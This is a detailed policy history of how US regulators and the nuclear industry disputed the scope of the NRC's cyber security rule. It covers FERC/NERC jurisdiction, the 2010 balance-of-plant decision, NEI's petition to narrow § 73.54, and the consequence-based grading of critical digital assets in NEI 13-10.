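To carry out Order 706-B, NERC had to list the equipment covered and set deadlines. The schedule it filed in September 2009 did not make clear to FERC when the standards would take effect, because one of the possible deadlines depended on an unfinished decision about which systems the standards covered. Meanwhile, the NRC worked with both organisations on dividing responsibilities. It updated its general agreement with FERC in September and signed a memorandum on cyber security with NERC on 30 December.

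FERC's *Order Addressing Compliance Filing and Approving Implementation Plan* (2010) describes a "Bright-Line Test" that NERC proposed in January 2010. NERC would hold regional workshops and then ask each licensee, in a survey, to identify every structure, system and component that contained cyber assets. Licensees would have 30 days to answer. NERC could visit sites to check the answers, and would then decide with the NRC which regulator was responsible for what. It expected to finish within eight months of FERC's approval.

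FERC approved the plan on 18 March 2010. A plant would have to comply by the latest of three dates: 18 months after approval, ten months after the scope decision, or, for work that needed an outage, six months after the first refuelling outage that came at least 18 months after approval. A late scope decision could therefore delay the compliance deadline. FERC noticed this and told NERC to report any delay.

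Exelon, a large nuclear operator, objected that the survey required plants to answer before they had finished the NRC's process for identifying critical digital assets. Until they finished, they would not know for certain which equipment § 73.54 covered. Exelon asked FERC to have NERC coordinate the survey with the NRC's process or keep the exemption process open. FERC declined to intervene and left the details to NERC and the NRC.

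Two days before that approval, the commissions had held another joint meeting. The NRC's transcript, *Joint Meeting of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2010), records FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, saying he looked forward to hearing where staff had drawn the "line of demarcation" between power plant and grid equipment. But NERC had not yet surveyed the plants. Balch & Bingham's *NERC Seeks to Shorten Time for Comment on Survey for Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a note on the law firm's blog, reports that NERC soon sought to cut the public comment period on the survey from 45 days to 14 to meet an October deadline.

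Answers to the survey, which was meant to establish how much of the plant the NRC's cyber rule covered, were due on 24 June 2010. The NRC's *Talking Points*, a staff history of the dispute, reports that every licensee said its balance-of-plant systems could affect reactivity if compromised, and were therefore all important to safety and covered by the rule. These answers extended the rule's coverage to the plant's outer edge.

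The licensees' unanimity is hard to take entirely at face value, because plant designs differ and FERC had been told to expect a different line at each plant. The licensees also had an obvious reason to prefer this answer, which would free them from the CIP standards altogether. But NEI had made almost the same argument in 2008, so they did not invent it for the survey. The physics behind the argument is sound for feedwater and turbine controls, but less obviously so for every system in the balance of plant, as the licensees claimed.

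NERC accepted the result on 9 August, about six weeks after the answers were due, on two conditions. Each licensee had to send the NRC a letter listing the balance-of-plant equipment it considered important to safety, and submit a revised cyber security plan for approval. Licensees sent the letters and promised to revise their plans, but neither the licensees nor NERC could settle the meaning of an NRC regulation. Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010) records that NERC told FERC on 15 October it could not fix a final date until the NRC confirmed the plants' answers.

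### From a "nexus" to reactivity

The Commission decided six days later, and the NRC's secretary sent the staff the decision in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2010), a memorandum known as SRM-COMWCO-10-0001. The commissioners had determined "as a matter of policy" that § 73.54 should be interpreted to include balance-of-plant structures, systems and components with "a nexus to radiological health and safety". They asserted that the NRC had the statutory authority to do this and concluded that it would improve nuclear safety and regulatory efficiency.

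The NRC probably had to refer to radiological health and safety for its decision to be lawful. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC protect the public from the hazards of nuclear material. FERC had made this point in Order 706-B, citing a 1983 Supreme Court decision that Congress had left the sale and supply of electricity to other authorities. The NRC could not regulate turbine controllers just to maintain the electricity supply. It needed a radiological reason, and it relied on a "nexus" to radiological health and safety without specifying how close the connection had to be.

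The Commission left that to the staff, who had until 18 November to explain how they would carry out the decision. They responded with SECY-10-0153, which the NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2010* dates to 19 November. According to Gross, the staff identified the equipment with a nexus as anything in the balance of plant that could directly or indirectly affect reactivity. Such equipment counted as important to safety, so it fell within the first category of functions in § 73.54(a)(1).

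This was essentially the licensees' survey answer turned into a regulatory test. Its advantage is that engineers can apply it by tracing how a controller changes the flow of steam or water and calculating what happens in the core, whereas they cannot measure a "nexus".

The word "indirectly" causes the trouble. A turbine takes energy from the reactor, so nearly anything that changes the turbine's load or steam supply will alter reactivity to some extent. Even the cooling controls on the plant's main transformer can affect reactivity. If they fail, the transformer may overheat and disconnect, which trips the turbine, and at high power a turbine trip usually trips the reactor. The test also has no threshold for the size of the change. Operators deliberately change reactivity whenever they raise or lower power, so a change in itself is not evidence of danger.

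NEI's screening guidance supplied part of the missing limit with a further test of whether the equipment could cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance. Plants still disagreed about how large a disturbance had to be to count.

### Whether the rule already reached this equipment

The text of § 73.54 did not change in 2010, so formally the Commission interpreted an existing rule. That interpretation is arguably correct. The rule covers systems "associated with" important-to-safety functions, and both terms are broad. A feedwater controller that can force an emergency shutdown has some association with the shutdown function. The Maintenance Rule already treated such equipment as relevant to safety, and the companies that ran the plants agreed.

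The grid also links continuity of power to nuclear safety. At the March 2010 meeting David Matthews, who headed the NRC's division for licensing new reactors, explained that off-site electricity is the preferred source of power for shutting a reactor down safely. Plants have emergency generators on site, but operators prefer not to depend on them. An attack that trips a large plant removes a major source of supply from the grid just when the plant needs to draw on it. The connection is real, but the same reasoning would apply to a big coal-fired station nearby, since an attack there could weaken the same grid, and nobody proposed to put that station under § 73.54.

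The history counts against the claim that the rule had always covered this equipment. NRC staff told FERC in April 2008 that the rule would not extend to power continuity systems, and they said in November that much of the plant was not directly regulated. FERC based Order 706-B on those statements. NRC staff later confirmed that they had not considered many balance-of-plant systems to be within the rule and had expected the CIP standards to cover them. Vietti-Cook also asked the staff, in the memorandum, whether the decision would require rulemaking or changes to inspections, which suggests that the commissioners did not think they were merely restating what the rule already required. The NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, a later text of its guidance, describes the decision as bringing under § 73.54 digital assets that FERC's regulations had previously covered.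 Licensees had to revise their security plans to include them.

On balance, the rule's wording allows the 2010 reading, but that reading made the rule broader than the NRC had understood and explained it to be. The expansion came in two stages, and the first is easier to defend. A test based on a nexus to radiological safety could have included the feedwater controller, because it can force a shutdown and start the safety pumps, while leaving out equipment whose failure would barely disturb the reactor. The reactivity test drops that distinction and covers any device that affects the core, whether or not the effect could contribute to a release of radiation.

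Gross, writing for NEI in 2020, says that the NRC expanded its rule in 2010 and that FERC issued Order 706-B in response, which implies that FERC was covering what the NRC had left out. But FERC issued the order on 19 March 2009. It had therefore already given the balance of plant a cyber regulator when the NRC widened its own rule, which the NRC did after the licensees said that they belonged under it. The immediate problem in 2010 was thus more about which agency should regulate the equipment than about whether any agency would.

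### One regulator, and a longer list

The NRC wrote to NERC on 26 November 2010, a week after the staff's paper. According to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards and Nuclear Balance of Plant* (2010), the agency concluded from the survey that no balance-of-plant equipment at its licensed plants would fall under the CIP standards. That conclusion is broader than the Commission's decision a month earlier, which covered only equipment with a nexus to radiological safety. The two are consistent only if all balance-of-plant equipment has such a nexus, and the main evidence for that was the licensees' own answers.

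In principle, this could have opened a small new gap. A plant might decide that a balance-of-plant device could not cause a large enough disturbance to count as a critical digital asset. Under Order 706-B, the CIP standards would still have covered that device by default. After November 2010 they no longer would, even if its failure would noticeably reduce the power supplied to the grid.

FERC dismissed NERC's filing in March 2011. By then no balance-of-plant equipment at these plants remained under the CIP standards, so a timetable for applying them was unnecessary. The NRC had promised in its November letter to review its memoranda with FERC and NERC, but it did not complete a new one with FERC until September 2015 or renew the one with NERC until that December.

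Licensees got most of what they had asked for in 2008. They had one cyber regulator and one set of inspections, and they did not have to argue with NERC over exceptions for individual machines. FERC and NERC no longer had to worry that part of the plant was unregulated, but they gave up direct control over equipment that matters a good deal to the grid. The NRC gained authority over machines that can trip a reactor, which has some safety value. It also became responsible for a large class of devices that, if attacked, would most likely cause a loss of electricity.

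As a result, nuclear plants had more digital assets to protect. A turbine controller at a nuclear plant became a candidate for the full programme against radiological sabotage, with well over a hundred security controls to consider, while an identical one at a gas-fired plant would have come under the CIP standards, which start from the plant's importance to the grid. Gross reports that the reactivity wording brought a "considerable number" of digital assets into scope, and that plants which read it strictly protected more of them than the CIP standards required of non-nuclear generators. Gross gives no count, and NEI was by then asking the NRC to relax the screening, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though there is little doubt that the number rose.

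The difference grew in November 2012, when NERC adopted a version of the CIP standards that sorts systems into high, medium and low impact and sets controls accordingly. Nuclear plants did not benefit because they had left that regime two years earlier. In June 2014, NEI petitioned the NRC to narrow § 73.54, six years after assuring FERC that the rule covered almost everything in the plant. NEI did not propose adding similar grading for balance-of-plant equipment to the NRC's guidance until 2020.

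## The industry petition to limit the rule to core damage, fuel sabotage and reactor shutdown

On 12 June 2014, five years after the NRC published § 73.54, NEI petitioned the agency to narrow the rule. In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, NEI's chief nuclear officer (Pietrangelo, 2014) proposed that licensees protect only the digital systems that serve equipment needed to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage, or equipment whose failure would cause a reactor scram. The NRC numbered the petition PRM-73-18 and denied it on 10 August 2021.

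### The proposed amendment

NEI proposed keeping the rule's opening duty to defend against the design basis threat and replacing the list of functions below it. The change would have removed safety-related, important-to-safety, security, emergency preparedness and support functions as categories. A device serving one of these functions would have stayed on a plant's list of protected devices only if it met one of the two new tests.

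The core damage and spent fuel test comes from § 73.55, the section on physical protection. Under it, licensees identify "target sets", which are combinations of equipment and operator actions whose complete loss would probably damage the core. They protect those sets against armed assault, insiders, and bombs delivered by land or water. A vehicle barrier, for example, has to stand far enough away to protect the equipment needed to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. Cyber attack is the only threat for which licensees have to protect a much larger set of equipment. Pietrangelo wanted the same set to apply to every kind of attack.

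The scram test had a different purpose, which was to keep the plant under a single regulator. Pietrangelo acknowledged that the NRC's 2010 decision on the balance of plant had brought in equipment that was not strictly needed to prevent sabotage. Dropping that equipment would have returned it to FERC and the CIP standards, which the industry did not want. NEI therefore kept anything that could trip the reactor, out to the plant's first connection with the transmission system. This makes the amendment less principled than the argument for it, because it would have kept a turbine controller on the list but probably removed the system for warning off-site authorities of a radiation release.

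NEI's main evidence was an industry benchmarking exercise, which it had presented to the Commission at a closed briefing in February 2014. Fewer than 10 percent of the listed assets were associated with safety-related functions, and fewer than 1 percent had a "nexus" to radiological sabotage. The first figure is fairly informative, because plants already label their safety-related equipment. The second depends on how close a connection NEI required to count as a nexus, and the two sides disagreed about how close it had to be.

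NRC regulations require repeated criminal, credit and psychological checks on staff who have access to, extensive knowledge of or administrative control over the systems covered by § 73.54. Pietrangelo complained that listing more assets subjected more employees to these checks. When some commenters later raised the cost of the access rules, the NRC dismissed the point as outside the petition's scope, saying the petition did not discuss those rules. The petition does discuss them, so this part of the denial is mistaken.

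NEI had considered asking for new guidance instead of a new rule. It decided that revising RG 5.71 and NEI 10-04 would not give licensees the same long-term stability, since guidance is easier to change.

### Whether the industry had fair warning

The NRC grouped NEI's case into five assertions and rejected each one. In the first, a procedural objection, NEI argued that the list of functions in § 73.54(a)(1) did not appear until the final rule in 2009, so nobody could comment on it, and that its practical effect was probably not clear at the time.

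The NRC replied that its 2006 proposal had already covered computer systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of a protected computer system, the agency had responded with a more detailed list. It considered the final wording a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal and so not in need of a second round of comment.

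NEI reasonably complained that the wording was looser in the 2009 rule than in the 2006 proposal, but that does not justify the amendment NEI wanted. The 2006 proposal also covered security and emergency preparedness, and it did not limit the cyber provisions to systems that could cause core damage. Returning to that wording would have tightened the language slightly and left most of the disputed categories in place.

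### Direct and indirect causes of sabotage

Second, NEI asserted that the NRC had only ever meant to prevent radiological sabotage, and that the list of functions went beyond this aim. Pietrangelo quoted NRC officials in support. In a January 2010 letter, Richard Correia, who headed the NRC's security policy division, described the rule's "primary intent" as protecting systems whose compromise could lead to radiological sabotage. Commissioner William Ostendorff gave a similar account in the September 2010 memorandum that led to the balance-of-plant decision.

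These statements make the purpose of the rule fairly clear, but not how directly a device must contribute to the harm to be covered. Neither man limited the rule to direct causes, and Ostendorff recommended in the same memorandum that it cover the balance of plant. The NRC answered that it had made a "conscious and deliberate decision" to include systems that could affect the protected functions, even though some could not directly damage the core or the spent fuel.

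The legal definition of radiological sabotage supports the NRC's position. Section 73.2 covers deliberate acts that could "directly or indirectly" endanger the public through exposure to radiation, as Pietrangelo himself noted. NEI answered that § 73.55 turns this broad definition into a practical measure of success, which is preventing significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The NRC agreed that a cyber security programme must prevent both, but insisted that some assets could contribute to them indirectly.

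Differences in attack pathways are a strong reason to doubt that one list of equipment can serve for every part of the design basis threat. A truck bomb has to be near the equipment it destroys, so a licensee can draw a boundary around that equipment. A cyber attacker can start at an unimportant computer and move through the network to an important one. To protect the same pump, the licensee may therefore have to protect many more devices against a cyber attack than against a truck bomb.

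NEI's amendment may still have protected the pathways to safety equipment. The proposed text kept the phrase "associated with", and Pietrangelo explained that licensees would have to identify any digital system whose compromise would impair the equipment that prevents core damage. A technician's laptop that could load a false setting into a reactor protection processor would probably still qualify. In its replies, the NRC repeatedly described NEI's test as covering only assets that could "directly" cause damage, but that word is not in the proposed amendment. The two sides may have disagreed less about these pathways than the denial suggests.

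Security systems were more of a problem for NEI. A disabled alarm does not damage fuel, but it may help armed attackers reach the equipment that protects the fuel. Under the amendment, a plant would have had to decide whether each camera, lock and alarm was "necessary" to prevent core damage. Pietrangelo said the new wording would replace the security category but did not explain which of these devices the rule would still cover. One commenter suggested clearer wording that named target sets and "credited security system equipment".

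The sides disagreed most plainly about emergency preparedness. Blocking the telephone link to local authorities cannot melt the core, even indirectly. The NRC included such systems because they limit the consequences of sabotage once it occurs. That reasoning fits the definition in § 73.2, since people who are warned late may receive more radiation, but it fits poorly with a measure of success that counts only damage to the fuel. If the purpose of the rule is to protect the public from exposure, the NRC's position is the better one. Section 73.54 also names emergency preparedness explicitly, and NEI lacked the strong evidence it needed to show that the Commission had not meant to include it.

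It is hard to decide how far "indirectly" should reach. In *Russian Cyber Attacks Call for Stringent Security Standards at US Nuclear Plants*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2018) warned that hackers might break into a plant's administrative systems to find or plant compromising information about key staff, then coerce them into helping with an attack. This threat is believable, but a rule that addressed it would have to cover personnel files and perhaps office email. The NRC applies a much narrower test, which is whether the compromise of an asset could adversely affect a protected function, although "could" leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever fills in the form.

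### Fax machines, radios and the plant process computer

Third, NEI asserted that the rule made licensees protect hundreds or thousands of assets with no connection to sabotage. Pietrangelo reported that some plants had listed most of their digital equipment, including portable devices. The petition's examples were digital indicators on non-safety equipment, fax machines, hand-held calibration devices, radios, pagers, and calculators used by emergency preparedness staff.

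The NRC denied that the rule required this. It read § 73.54(a)(2) as limiting protection to assets that could adversely affect one of the protected functions. But it would not say that any of NEI's examples fell outside the rule, because that depended on each licensee's analysis of its own site.

The examples show why the agency was cautious. A fax machine in an accounts office is irrelevant to safety, but one that a plant relies on to notify the authorities of an emergency has a protected function. A radio's importance likewise depends on whether a guard or a warehouse worker uses it. The hand-held calibration device was probably NEI's weakest example, because technicians use such devices to adjust instruments, and a corrupted one could make several safety instruments read wrongly. The calculator was a better example. It might give a wrong figure in an emergency, but an attacker would have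 trouble tampering with one that has fixed software and no connections.

Commenters added harder cases. One complained that inspectors were treating backup valve position indicators as critical digital assets, which added hundreds of components to a plant's list. Operators may look at these indicators when something has gone wrong. The commenter argued that a compromised indicator might delay their response but would not affect safety. Whether a delay affects safety depends on the valve and how much time the operators have. The commenter also assumed that an attacker would blank the indicator, but a false reading might lead operators to do the wrong thing. Still, the commenter's point is fair if the plant has another reliable way to check the valve.

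Two submissions objected to covering the plant process computer, which typically collects readings from across the plant and displays them to operators. Its importance depends on what it connects to and how much operators rely on it. It may only receive data through a one-way device at one site and share a network with control equipment at another. The NRC again left the question to the site-specific analysis.

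Nine submissions gave examples of equipment that the rule should not cover, including wireless crane controls and cameras. Lyman cited cranes and closed-circuit cameras as equipment that did need protection. He meant cranes that move highly radioactive spent fuel, which an attacker might manipulate to cause an accident, and cameras that guards use to watch the site. A crane in a turbine hall and a crane over a spent fuel pool could have the same controller, so a single ruling on "crane controls" would be wrong for one of them.

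The NRC's refusal to rule on devices was therefore sensible in general, but it gave licensees little practical help. No plant could use the denial to justify removing any item from its list, and the same argument about the same model of indicator could recur at every site. The NRC did decide about a class of equipment when it treated test and maintenance equipment for safety systems as within the rule. It could presumably also have excluded a few devices that are almost always harmless.

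### The balance of plant and the early violations

NEI's fourth assertion concerned the 2010 decision on the balance of plant, which Pietrangelo described as an expansion of the rule. The NRC denied this, arguing that the 2006 proposal and the 2009 rule had both covered indirect causes. That argument is hard to reconcile with what NRC staff had told FERC in 2008.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had also moved away from its 2008 claim that the NRC already regulated the whole plant. In *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, a public summary of its case, NEI maintained that most of the thousands of listed assets were outside the NRC's purview because they had no connection to radiological safety or security. NEI could hold both views, since the listed assets include much besides turbine equipment. But it was asking the NRC to be the only cyber regulator on the site while regulating much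 less of it.

NEI's fifth assertion was that inspection results showed the rule's wording was at fault. By 1 March 2014, the NRC had carried out 24 inspections of the interim milestones. It had found 20 violations at 17 sites under the milestone for identifying critical systems and assets, and another 21 under a later milestone for digital assets that could affect target sets. Of those 21, 13 were also failures of identification. NEI argued that the 33 identification failures had little or no safety significance, and thought they gave the public a false impression of weak security.

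The NRC replied that it had phased in the rule to find such mistakes before plants completed their programmes. It had not cited licensees that had made a "good faith" effort to comply. It saw nothing wrong with the wording and noted that NEI had produced no evidence about public opinion.

The violations support NEI less than they appear to. The 13 failures under the later milestone involved assets that could affect target sets. NEI's amendment was meant to keep those assets in the rule, so plants would probably have had similar trouble identifying them under the new text. The violations do help to explain the long lists, since they gave other licensees a reason to add anything doubtful. The NRC's own inspections were therefore part of the cause of what it called an "implementation issue".

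### The comments

The NRC received 19 submissions by the deadline of 8 December 2014. Fifteen supported the petition, two opposed it and two made other observations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRM-73-18* (2020), an index of the letters, lists twelve from companies that own or run nuclear plants, or from groups and stations acting for them. The majority in favour therefore reflects the interests of those who had to pay for the rule more than any wider agreement. The longest letter, from the Foundation for Resilient Societies, ran to 45 pages, and no other exceeded ten.

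Supporters argued that money spent on harmless devices could not go toward modifications that would make plants safer. Some thought that plants already protected most of their digital equipment adequately through locked areas, isolated networks, controls on design changes, and routine testing. One submission added that emergency communications normally have several backups. On existing protections, the NRC said that if a licensee's analysis showed that current controls protected a critical digital asset from cyber attack, the licensee did not need to add more. The asset would stay on the list, but listing it would cost much less.

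Eleven submissions suggested making NEI's changes through a separate rule that the NRC was already preparing on reporting cyber security events. The agency finished that rule in November 2015 without taking up the petition.

The two opponents argued that attacks on safety-related and important-to-safety functions could cause or contribute to a core melt. They also warned that a plant could not meet its duty to notify emergency responders if an attacker had disabled its communications. The NRC agreed on both points. One opponent described how a well-meaning employee could carry an infected storage device to a system isolated from the outside world. Another concern was that a narrower rule would leave plants more dependent on electricity from the grid, and so more exposed to a long power failure.

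Joe Weiss, a control systems specialist who submitted one of the 19 letters, also attacked the petition publicly in *The arrogance of the US nuclear power industry* (2014). He argued that the categories NEI wanted to delete had already contributed to core melts and scrams, though he gave no examples there. He also said the petition would exclude safety-related functions outright, which is an overstatement because safety systems needed to prevent core damage would have remained covered. His objection applies better to equipment that can contribute to an accident but is not strictly needed to prevent one.

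Lyman conceded that the most critical safety equipment at US plants was analogue and largely immune to cyber attack. This may partly explain why NEI found so few digital assets with a link to sabotage, and it gives some support to the view that plants were spending heavily on minor risks. But it also means that a cyber attacker would have to work through other systems, such as locks, alarms, communications and fuel-handling cranes. The amendment would have removed coverage of most of these systems or put it in doubt.

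### Seven years of delay and a partial concession

Plants finished putting their full cyber security programmes in place by the end of 2017, while the petition to narrow those programmes was still open. In January 2019 the NRC began a general assessment of the programme, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reported was based partly on NEI's petition. At the opening meeting, industry representatives again questioned how many assets they should have to treat as critical. The petition was still undecided in July 2020, when the NRC wrote to NEI about its status (Lopez, *Status Update*, 2020). The NRC staff submitted the denial to the commissioners in *SECY-21-0011* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021).

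By then an amendment could have reduced the cost of maintaining the programmes, but not the cost of the original assessments. The industry had therefore lost much of its case through the delay, whether or not the NRC's reasons were sound.

In denying the petition, the NRC conceded that its 2009 regulatory analysis had underestimated the rule's cost and that plants had identified far more critical digital assets than it had expected. Two licensees had told the Commission as early as February 2014 that their costs substantially exceeded the official estimates. The NRC also accepted that many licensees had drawn up their lists conservatively, and that some might have included assets that could not harm a protected function. It gave no new cost estimate and no typical number of assets, so the size of the error is not public. It also did not recalculate in the denial whether the rule's benefits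 still justified its cost.

These facts largely support both NEI's complaint about the burden and the NRC's reading of the rule. A plant could have thousands of unnecessary entries on its list even if the rule required none of them. The NRC concluded that it should change the instructions for making the list and leave the rule alone. It expected better guidance to reduce both the number of critical digital assets and the cost of protecting them.

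The denial therefore left guidance to settle how licensees could identify critical assets more precisely, how they could match controls to the consequences of a compromise, and when alternative means of protection would be enough. NEI 13-10 already partly covered the matching of controls to consequences. By the time of the denial, the NRC had reviewed NEI proposals for screening safety-related, important-to-safety, balance-of-plant and emergency preparedness assets. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), an NRC notice published seven months later, announced a draft revision of RG 5.71 that referred to the industry's papers on all four groups.

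The Nuclear Energy Institute thus obtained some of the relief it had sought, but in the form it had considered less secure. In comments on an earlier draft of the revised guide, it had said that inspections since the end of 2017 still showed a gap between how the NRC and the industry read the rule. It wanted the revision to close that gap but opposed rewriting the whole guide.

The functions in § 73.54(a)(1) did not change, and the NRC still described the rule in those terms in a June 2026 proposal. The same proposal would replace the § 73.55 standard that NEI had wanted to borrow. Licensees would instead have to prevent any release of radioactive material above set dose limits, because "core damage" does not describe the main danger at every new type of reactor.

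## Grading the asset list by consequence

A plant can spend less on a critical digital asset (CDA) in two ways. It can keep the device on its list and apply fewer security controls, or it can take the device off the list, so that the controls in the plant's cyber security plan no longer apply to it. NEI 13-10, which the industry introduced in 2014, reduced the controls. NEI white papers from 2019 onwards were meant to shorten the list. The functions named in § 73.54 stayed the same throughout.

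A device with light security controls still has an entry in the plant's records, and somebody still has to check its connections and deal with newly discovered flaws in its software. Most of that work ends when a device comes off the asset list.

### Direct and indirect assets

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) published Revision 0 of NEI 13-10 in January 2014, five months before it petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule. It wrote the document to deal with plants' long lists of critical digital assets (CDAs), which it had found even at plants with no digital safety-related systems. The document classifies CDAs as direct or indirect, mainly by how soon their compromise could cause harm.

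The legal basis for grading is a clause in licensees' security plans that lets them replace a listed control with an alternative giving at least the same protection. In a later edition, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued that a low-consequence device with a short set of basic protections is as well protected as one with all the technical controls in the plan. This is a generous reading of "the same protection", because the device with only basic protections is probably easier to take over, and the two are equally protected only if protection means keeping the plant from harm.

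Under Revision 0, a CDA is indirect if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its compromise would not directly affect equipment that performs safety or security functions;
- nobody relies on it as the only indicator or alarm for a safety or security decision;
- the plant can detect the compromise and compensate for it before it harms a direct CDA or a safety or security function.

A direct CDA is one whose compromise could immediately harm an SSEP function, or one that staff rely on to perform such a function or make decisions about it. Equipment that supports those systems is also direct. Every CDA counts as direct until somebody shows otherwise. Redundancy is not enough to show this, so a licensee cannot call a pump's controller indirect just because the plant has a second pump.

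NEI's examples of direct CDAs included the speed controllers on emergency diesel generators, pressure instruments that feed the reactor protection system, digital feedwater controls and the servers in security alarm stations. They also included any device that could change the plant's electrical output by 300 megawatts or more in less than 15 minutes, a threshold that seems to reflect harm to the grid more than harm to the public.

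### The decision sequence

A team using Revision 0 takes each CDA through these steps:

1. Is the CDA associated with emergency preparedness, including communications with people off site, or does it support equipment that is? If yes, go to step 2. If no, go to step 4.
2. Has the alternate means test (below) shown that the plant can still perform the emergency function? If yes, go to step 3. If no, go to step 4.
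3. Does the CDA meet minimum criteria d to g (below)? If yes, stop, because the existing controls are adequate. If no, put those criteria in place or go to step 4.
4. Is the CDA indirect? If yes, go to step 5. If no, go to step 7.
5. Has the licensee documented and put in place the analysis of detection and response times? If yes, go to step 6. If no, go to step 7.
6. Does the CDA meet all the minimum criteria? If yes, stop. If no, put them in place or go to step 7.
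7. Address the full set of controls in the security plan.

None of the seven steps ends with the device leaving the list. Revision 0 only changes how much protection a listed device needs.

Whether a device counts as indirect depends largely on the time analysis in step 5. The licensee first determines how long it has between the compromise of the device and harm to a direct CDA or an SSEP function. It then documents how staff would detect the compromise and respond to it in every operating mode. Finally, it must show that staff can detect and respond to the compromise before the harm occurs. A device that could do serious damage may therefore still count as indirect, provided the damage would develop slowly and staff are sure to notice the compromise in time.

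For emergency preparedness, the alternate means test has five parts. The plant must have another way to perform the function. This alternative must be administrative, non-digital or adequately independent of the device, so that one attack could not disable both. NEI's examples of independent pairs include an ordinary telephone exchange with satellite phones, and a plant's own weather tower with data from a weather service. The licensee must have documented the alternative in a plan, policy or procedure. Staff must check the primary equipment often enough to find and deal with an attack before it impairs the response to a radiological emergency, and they must be trained in the alternative. Devices that also serve safety or security functions do not qualify.

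The minimum criteria, which later editions call baseline criteria, are:

- (a) the device is in one of the plant's guarded areas, or has equivalent physical protection;
- (b) neither the device nor anything connected to it has wireless networking;
- (c) the device and anything connected to it have no link to outside networks, or sit behind a one-way device;
- (d) the plant controls the use of portable media and mobile devices with it;
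- (e) staff evaluate changes to it before making them;
- (f) staff check it, or the equipment it affects, often enough to find an attack before harm follows;
- (g) the licensee continues to monitor and assess its security.

Emergency preparedness devices with a good alternative need only the last four. This makes sense for a telephone exchange, which cannot do its job without outside connections.

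### From Revision 1 to Revision 6

Revision 1 added a template and worked examples. Revision 2 (NEI, 2014) supplied ready-made control assessments for certain classes of direct CDAs, and Revision 4 covered further classes. These devices were still classified as direct, but licensees no longer had to analyse every control from scratch.

Revision 3 introduced a shorter process for some balance-of-plant CDAs and removed some earlier examples of direct CDAs. Revision 5 followed in February 2017, after a 2016 workshop that NRC staff observed. Revision 5 sorted CDAs into the four classes in the table, and Revision 6 kept this structure. A device with several functions goes into the most consequential class that applies.

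| Class | What qualifies | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | Supports only emergency preparedness, and the plant has an independent alternative that it can use in time | Criteria d to g |
| Balance of plant | On the list only because it could affect reactivity and cause an unplanned shutdown or disturbance | Criteria a to g, plus six further controls if it could trip the reactor |
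| Indirect | Performs no safety function, is not the sole means of performing a security function, and the plant can detect and offset its compromise before harm | Criteria a to g |
| Direct | Any other CDA | All the technical controls in the security plan, or justified alternatives |

To put a device in the balance-of-plant class, a licensee must answer "yes" to the reactivity question in NEI 10-04 and "no" to the other five questions about importance to safety. The six further controls for devices that could trip the reactor cover user accounts, passwords, failed logins and software updates. NEI added them to match the CIP standards, and licensees apply them where the device's technology allows.

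The licensee does not have to work out detection times for this class. NEI argued that these devices cannot harm safety functions because the plant's accident analysis already covers their failure, operators can keep the plant within its safety limits, and the safety equipment is isolated from them. The first two reasons are fairly persuasive. Plants already have to withstand losses of feedwater and turbine trips from ordinary causes, and a cyber attack that only produces the same event should be no worse. The third reason depends on each site's network design, so it may not hold everywhere.

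Revision 5 also changed the first condition for an indirect CDA. Revision 0 required only that a compromise of the device have no "direct impact" on the protected functions, but Revision 5 required that it have no "adverse impact". Taken literally, the new wording excludes every device that could eventually do harm, so the time analysis would have no purpose. The conditions make sense together only if the first refers to harm that happens too quickly for anyone to prevent.

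The NRC objected to a different change of wording. Earlier editions had kept devices that performed "safety" functions out of the indirect class, but Revision 5 kept out only those that performed "safety-related" functions. The NRC explained in *Nuclear Energy Institute 13-10, "Cyber Security Control Assessments," Revision 5* (2017) that some equipment not classified as safety-related must still work during events that the main accident analysis does not cover. Devices serving that equipment would have lost their direct status, even though compromising them could seriously affect safety.

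The agency's letter of 21 July 2017 told NEI to restore the word "safety" and supplied a definition. Safety functions would include those performed by any equipment, whatever its classification, that the plant relies on to keep the reactor coolant in, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or prevent or limit a serious accidental release. NEI issued Revision 6, presumably with the wording the agency had demanded, on 31 August, and the NRC (2017) accepted it a week later.

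No one in this exchange proposed removing any device from the list, but the change could have cut the technical controls on important equipment from the full set to seven basic criteria. How a device is classified can therefore matter nearly as much as whether it is on the list.

### The 2019 assessment

NEI 13-10 reduced the work required for each entry, but plants still had to maintain long lists. An NRC team assessed the cyber security programme from January to May 2019. The NRC describes the team as independent and lists FERC among the outside parties it consulted. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Completes Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment* (2019) reports that the staff discussed a summary of the results at a public meeting on 17 June.

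Morgan Lewis (2019) reports that the team identified the scoping of CDAs as the main area for improvement. In a memorandum after the assessment, an NRC manager asked staff for a draft action plan by 20 September and told them to start on a risk-informed approach to scoping without waiting for the plan's approval. The resulting plan dealt separately with emergency preparedness, balance-of-plant, security, and safety-related and important-to-safety assets. It also covered definitions, security controls and inspections.

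NEI drafted a white paper for each of the four groups and proposed revisions to both NEI 10-04, which is used to identify CDAs, and NEI 13-10. This was a change of approach, because revisions to the identification step could take devices off the list altogether.

### Emergency preparedness: from lighter controls to removal

NEI's first paper, from October 2019, took the idea of alternate means from NEI 13-10 and applied it earlier in the process. Under Revision 6, a telephone exchange with a satellite phone as backup was a CDA with four basic protections. The exchange would not be a CDA under the white paper if the licensee could show that it would still be able to perform the emergency function after an attack on the exchange.

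NRC staff questioned the proposal at a meeting on 7 November, recorded in the NRC's *Notice of Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (2019). They asked how operators would realise that a digital indicator was showing false readings, since a backup is useful only if somebody knows to switch to it. They also insisted that having an alternative did not by itself justify removing a device, because the device might still be connected to other CDAs. Matt Coulter of Duke Energy, who had designed the changes, replied that checking connectivity was one of several steps before removal.

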